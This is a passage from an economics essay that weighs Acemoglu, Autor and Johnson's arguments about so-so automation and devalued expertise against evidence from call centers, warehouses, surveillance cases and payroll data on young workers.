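The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in August 2026 that Acemoglu contradicts himself on automation. In a paper with Autor and two others, Acemoglu found that places with lower birth rates later had faster wage growth, and suggested that a shortage of young workers had led firms to adopt labor-saving technology. But he has also warned that AI may push down wages without making workers more productive. Smith asks how such disappointing automation could make up for a shrinking workforce.

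The task model is consistent with both claims. When workers are scarce, wages are high, so a machine saves more money and displaces fewer people who want the job. Acemoglu also made his warning conditional on AI continuing along its current path. But Smith's objection does show that automation's general record isn't enough to support the warning. Supporting it requires evidence that AI in particular saves little, or that firms use it in the wrong places.

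Smith's objection also applies to Johnson, who co-wrote neither of the works Smith contrasts but makes the same warning about AI and draws on the same model. Smith adds that he disliked *Power and Progress*, though he names Johnson as its co-author only in a footnote, where he says he is focusing on Acemoglu because Acemoglu is the more prominent public figure.

*The Economist* published a broader attack on Acemoglu the same month. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*, the dispute concerned his theories about institutions and his skepticism toward technology. Smith quotes an unnamed economist from the article who complains that Acemoglu uses his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed."

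Acemoglu said that the article "feels like a hit piece." *The Economist* also printed a letter from him, according to Yıldız (2026), *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, in the Turkish newspaper *Dünya*. He wrote that if this was the best the magazine could do against 33 years of work, then it was the magazine's criticism that was unconvincing. With this remark he criticized the magazine more than he defended his views on AI.

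The criticism of Acemoglu's research on institutions also applies to Johnson, who shared the Nobel prize for it with him and Robinson. But even if that criticism were right, it would not show whether firms automate too much. The complaint about populist policies is more relevant to Johnson, who proposes many of the same ones. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against *The Economist* but also calls his proposals "all too vague."

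### Remedies other than taxes

Most of the essay's other proposals target a particular incentive. Government insurance pays for 43% of US health care, and public money funds 92% of school spending, so Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want public buyers to create a market for AI that supports nurses and teachers. Agencies would need to hire AI experts to do this well. Federal research grants could counter the appeal of AGI by funding work on how people and AI can make better decisions together, and competitive prizes would help avoid subsidizing failures. Stricter antitrust enforcement would give start-ups more customers and more ways to grow besides selling to a dominant firm. Looser licensing rules would let nurses and junior tradespeople use AI to take on work now reserved for others. Legal rights over one's expertise would make automation more expensive for employers who now train AI on their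 employees' work without paying extra. Giving workers a voice in how firms use AI could restrain managers who want to use it against them. None of these measures would make employers pay for the social costs of job loss, and worker voice could backfire. The rent study implies that a union that wins higher pay but no say over automation gives the employer another reason to replace its members.

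## What call centers, warehouses and generative AI show

Johnson and his co-authors often illustrate so-so automation with machines that most people have used as customers. These examples are easy to recognize, but they don't show how much the machines save.

### Phone menus and self-checkout

Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2019 paper gives automated phone menus as an example of a so-so technology. A company with a phone menu needs fewer people to answer calls. Callers sort themselves by pressing buttons, and those whose problem isn't on the menu still wait for an agent. Designing the menus creates little new work.

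An invented example shows how a cheap machine can save little. Suppose an agent handles a call for $5 and the menu costs 50 cents per caller. If the menu solves only one caller's problem in five, the company spends $2.50 on the menu for each call it takes off an agent. If the menu also wastes two minutes for each of the other four callers, and their time is worth $15 an hour, the full cost rises to $4.50. The company saves half the cost of the agent's call, but society saves only 10%.

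Self-checkout also moves work to the customer, and its savings depend on local wages. At a Brookings event where Johnson spoke, the economist Lant Pritchett complained that the French chain Carrefour was bringing self-checkout to Kenya, which he called "just a terrible idea" (transcript, Brookings, *People over Robots*, 2023). Pritchett argued that workers such as truck drivers are scarce in rich countries only because those countries keep out foreigners who would gladly do the jobs. In his view, this scarcity leads engineers there to invent machines to replace workers, and the machines then spread to countries with plenty of workers.

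A kiosk that is slightly cheaper than an American cashier could easily cost more than a Kenyan cashier, so the same machine can be so-so in one country and a waste of money in another. Carrefour presumably had some reason besides the wage bill for using the kiosks, so they weren't necessarily a mistake.

### An assistant for call center agents

Generative AI can also help call center agents instead of replacing them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a large call center that gave its agents an AI assistant. Agents received it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting for it.

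Call center agents with a generative AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more. Highly skilled agents gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

This is a sizable gain from a tool that leaves the agent in the job, but it doesn't guarantee more jobs for agents. If customers have the same number of problems, a call center whose agents work 15% faster needs 13% fewer agent hours. Employment grows only if better or cheaper support leads customers to ask for more of it, or if the company gives agents other work.

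The assistant also narrows the gap between beginners and experts. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call such tools "expertise-leveling" and don't count them as clearly good for workers, because they help newcomers but expose experienced workers to more competition.

SIEPR reports that employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown. Beginners may therefore have become more productive but found it harder to get hired. Companies may need fewer of them because each handles more calls, or chatbots may be answering the easy questions that beginners used to take. The employment figures can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a generally weak job market as the cause.

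Many companies cite AI when they announce layoffs, but SIEPR notes that some appear to be cutting staff to pay for AI investments or to reverse overhiring during the pandemic. Human resources executives say the effect of AI is easier to see in the jobs that companies merge or never fill.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehousing and delivery. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider this less of a success than it looks. In the task model, new work offsets displacement, but they distinguish new work, which requires new expertise, from more work of a familiar kind. Picking items from warehouse shelves was arguably a new occupation, but most people could learn it quickly, so it paid little. The total also leaves out any jobs lost at shops that competed with Amazon.

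Many of these jobs are now at risk from warehouse robots, and the three suggest this may be because the jobs require so little expertise. This does not fit well with the argument that firms automate jobs whose pay includes large worker rents. Low-paid warehouse workers probably have small rents, so automating their jobs should waste less than automating a well-paid factory job, and it also destroys less expertise. Workers who lose these jobs can still suffer badly, but neither the rent argument nor the expertise argument gives a strong reason to call the robots excessive. Whether the robots are so-so depends on how much they save per item, which the 2026 essay does not give.

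The three consider surveillance far more harmful than automation. They cite undercover reporting that warehouse workers skipped bathroom breaks to keep their jobs, and research linking monitoring to worse self-reported mental health. In Colombia, the contractor Teleperformance used AI to analyze video from cameras in call center employees' homes. The system marked people as idle if they stopped typing or moving the mouse for too long, and sent managers screenshots of employees who ate at their desks or looked at a phone.

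Surveillance can also lower pay, because employers who can watch workers have less need to pay extra to motivate them. The task model largely leaves out this harm, because the software takes over part of the supervisor's job and leaves the workers' tasks unchanged.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson explain what they want from AI by imagining three tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The work requires vocational training and federal certification.

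The first tool, the Automator, takes in images and sound through sensors on a hard hat and tells the wearer what to do. With it, anyone who can use basic tools and follow directions can service a plane, and its developers eventually want robots to do the physical work too. The Assistant advises trained mechanics on which tests to run, based on photographs and diagnostic data they upload. It also fills in paperwork and creates practice cases. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field that needs new expertise.

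According to the essay, expertise is valuable only if it is necessary and scarce. School crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000, although both direct traffic. Almost any adult can learn the first job within three days, while the second takes years of training. The Automator makes the mechanic's training unnecessary, so pay falls even if airlines hire more technicians. The Assistant makes the training more useful but lets junior mechanics compete with senior ones. Only Liftoff leaves no existing workers worse off, because the example assumes almost nobody does the job yet.

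The example is imaginary, including the field trials in which the Assistant improves repairs. It makes the distinctions clear, but it isn't evidence about how real tools turn out.

Phone menus are a counterexample to the essay's argument that automation, unlike an assistant, has to be nearly flawless. They often fail, but companies keep them because callers bear much of the burden. If firms rejected every flawed machine, there would be much less so-so automation.

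AI assistants that make mistakes can also do harm. SIEPR describes a study of Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom had an AI adviser. Less skilled entrepreneurs who used it had lower revenues and profits than those without it, because they were more likely to follow generic advice that didn't suit their business. In the call center, by contrast, the least skilled workers gained the most. An assistant is safest for beginners when they can recognize a bad suggestion, or when following one does little damage.

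### When the AI works well

Several of Johnson's recent examples involve AI that works well. In his April 2026 interview with Bloomberg's Enda Curran, which PropertyCasualty360 republished, he said the self-driving car company Waymo was succeeding "because it's good" and put its share of the San Francisco market at 20%. Uber and Lyft took business from taxi drivers but created work for other drivers. Waymo mostly replaces drivers with machines and leaves people odd jobs such as closing a stuck car door for $20.

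Johnson also described computer science students who had been learning to code since childhood and were now being told that AI did it better. He expected a net loss of good jobs, though not mass unemployment, with many people pushed out of the middle of the pay range.

Johnson made similar points in other interviews. The MIT Stone Center lists a June interview with the *Financial Times* under the headline "Nobody needs as many white-collar workers as they used to." According to MIT News, Johnson said in that interview that MIT was trying to bring AI into the curriculum while pushing harder on critical thinking and creating new products. In July he told Wong that banks would still need people to look after wealthy clients, but that AI could already handle much of the work of deciding where to invest, preparing statements and serving customers.

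Yet Johnson also told Curran that the productivity gains from AI seemed "a bit exaggerated," and that companies often adopted it to gain more control over workers. He gave no data for this. The two views can both be right if AI is excellent at some tasks and disappointing at others, but a program that codes better than a graduate for a small fraction of the salary doesn't count as so-so automation.

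Jason Furman (2026), who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's staff of 35 did. If the AI cost as much as five of the 25 salaries saved, it would cost a fifth as much as the people it replaced. In the earlier illustration with fixed capital, workers as a group stop losing at close to that ratio.

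Furman presents this as a thought experiment and accepts that he may be wrong. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do in future, which he considers more important. His estimate shows that a well-informed employer can expect large savings from AI, but nobody has tested the estimate on the council itself.

A low price isn't enough if the AI makes costly mistakes that nobody catches. Suppose again that an agent handles a call for $5. A machine now answers every call alone, and each wrong answer that an agent would have avoided causes $40 of damage:

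| Price per call | Extra wrong answers | Full cost per call | Compared with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 10% | $4.50 | 10% cheaper |
| 5 cents | 10% | $4.05 | 19% cheaper |
| 50 cents | 1% | $0.90 | 5.6 times cheaper |
| 5 cents | 1% | $0.45 | 11 times cheaper |

When one answer in ten is wrong, a tenfold fall in price hardly changes the result, but making the machine more reliable changes it a great deal. A company that doesn't pay for the damage considers only the price, so it would install the machine in all four cases. It would do so even if each mistake cost $50, which would raise the cost to society of the machine in the first row to $5.50 a call, more than the agent.

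So the same AI can be so-so for medical billing disputes and highly productive for resetting passwords. As reliability improves, the term "so-so" fits AI in general less well.

### From so-so automation to devalued expertise

The main text of the 2026 essay never uses the phrase "so-so." The closest it comes is calling incremental automation (doing existing tasks better, faster and more cheaply) "somewhat overrated." The main concern in the essay is that AI will make people's expertise less valuable, which can happen however productive the AI is. In the task model, a very large saving raises the average wage. A mechanic whose certificate has become worthless shares in that gain but may still end up much poorer.

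Screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but resisted AI in their 2023 strike. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that the reactions differed because screenwriters are paid for knowing how to craft a story, and AI threatens to make that knowledge less valuable.

Ride-hailing is a harder case. Apps let people work as drivers without knowing a city's streets, and many more did. According to the essay's notes, the number of US taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018. (The main text gives a rise of around 60%, which doesn't match.) Their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. Existing drivers lost, while customers and new drivers gained. The three don't count ride-hailing as pro-worker, though they acknowledge that newcomers now vastly outnumber the earlier drivers.

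This worry fits capable AI better than the original so-so argument, but it gives weaker grounds for calling automation excessive. Society loses little by leaving a so-so task to a person, but protecting the value of scarce expertise can raise prices for customers and leave fewer openings for people without the training. The essay's own proposal to loosen licensing rules would make some doctors' expertise less scarce.

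It is also hard to say which tools pass the test. The economist Joshua Gans complained that after reading the essay, he still didn't know what pro-worker AI was.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson tentatively call an AI search tool at the US patent office pro-worker, but its effect depends on how the office uses the time it saves. The tool cuts searches from hours to seconds. If examiners use that time to compare inventions more thoroughly, their judgment becomes more valuable. If they only process the same applications faster, the office may need fewer examiners.

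### Jobs and productivity so far

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, which serves about one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, find no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% for people of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

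Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to support workers. Johnson would predict this pattern, but it doesn't show that the automation is so-so, because payroll records don't measure how much the AI saved.

AI may not explain all of the decline either. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), and others blamed earlier overhiring in the technology sector. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. SIEPR adds that with extra controls,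 the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. That timing makes AI a more plausible cause, since the models of 2022 could do much less.

Broader figures show little displacement. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey report that AI has had any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity, which suggests that most of their firms have not yet changed much.

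Experiments on single tasks find larger effects. In one study SIEPR cites, programmers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished a task 56% faster. Another study found gains of 10% to 30%, depending on the company. AI that takes notes for doctors saved them only a little time, and they had to check the notes for errors. Even large time savings on one task may not make a whole firm much more productive if the work then has to wait for a person to do the next step.

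The payroll study is also relevant to the newer worry about expertise. Employment has fallen among young workers in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and risen among experienced workers in jobs that depend on knowledge gained through practice. AI may be devaluing what people learn in college while leaving experience valuable, at least for now. But companies that hire fewer beginners will eventually have fewer experienced workers. If expertise were losing its market value, pay should fall too. So far Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found the change mainly in employment rather than in base pay, which excludes bonuses and company shares.
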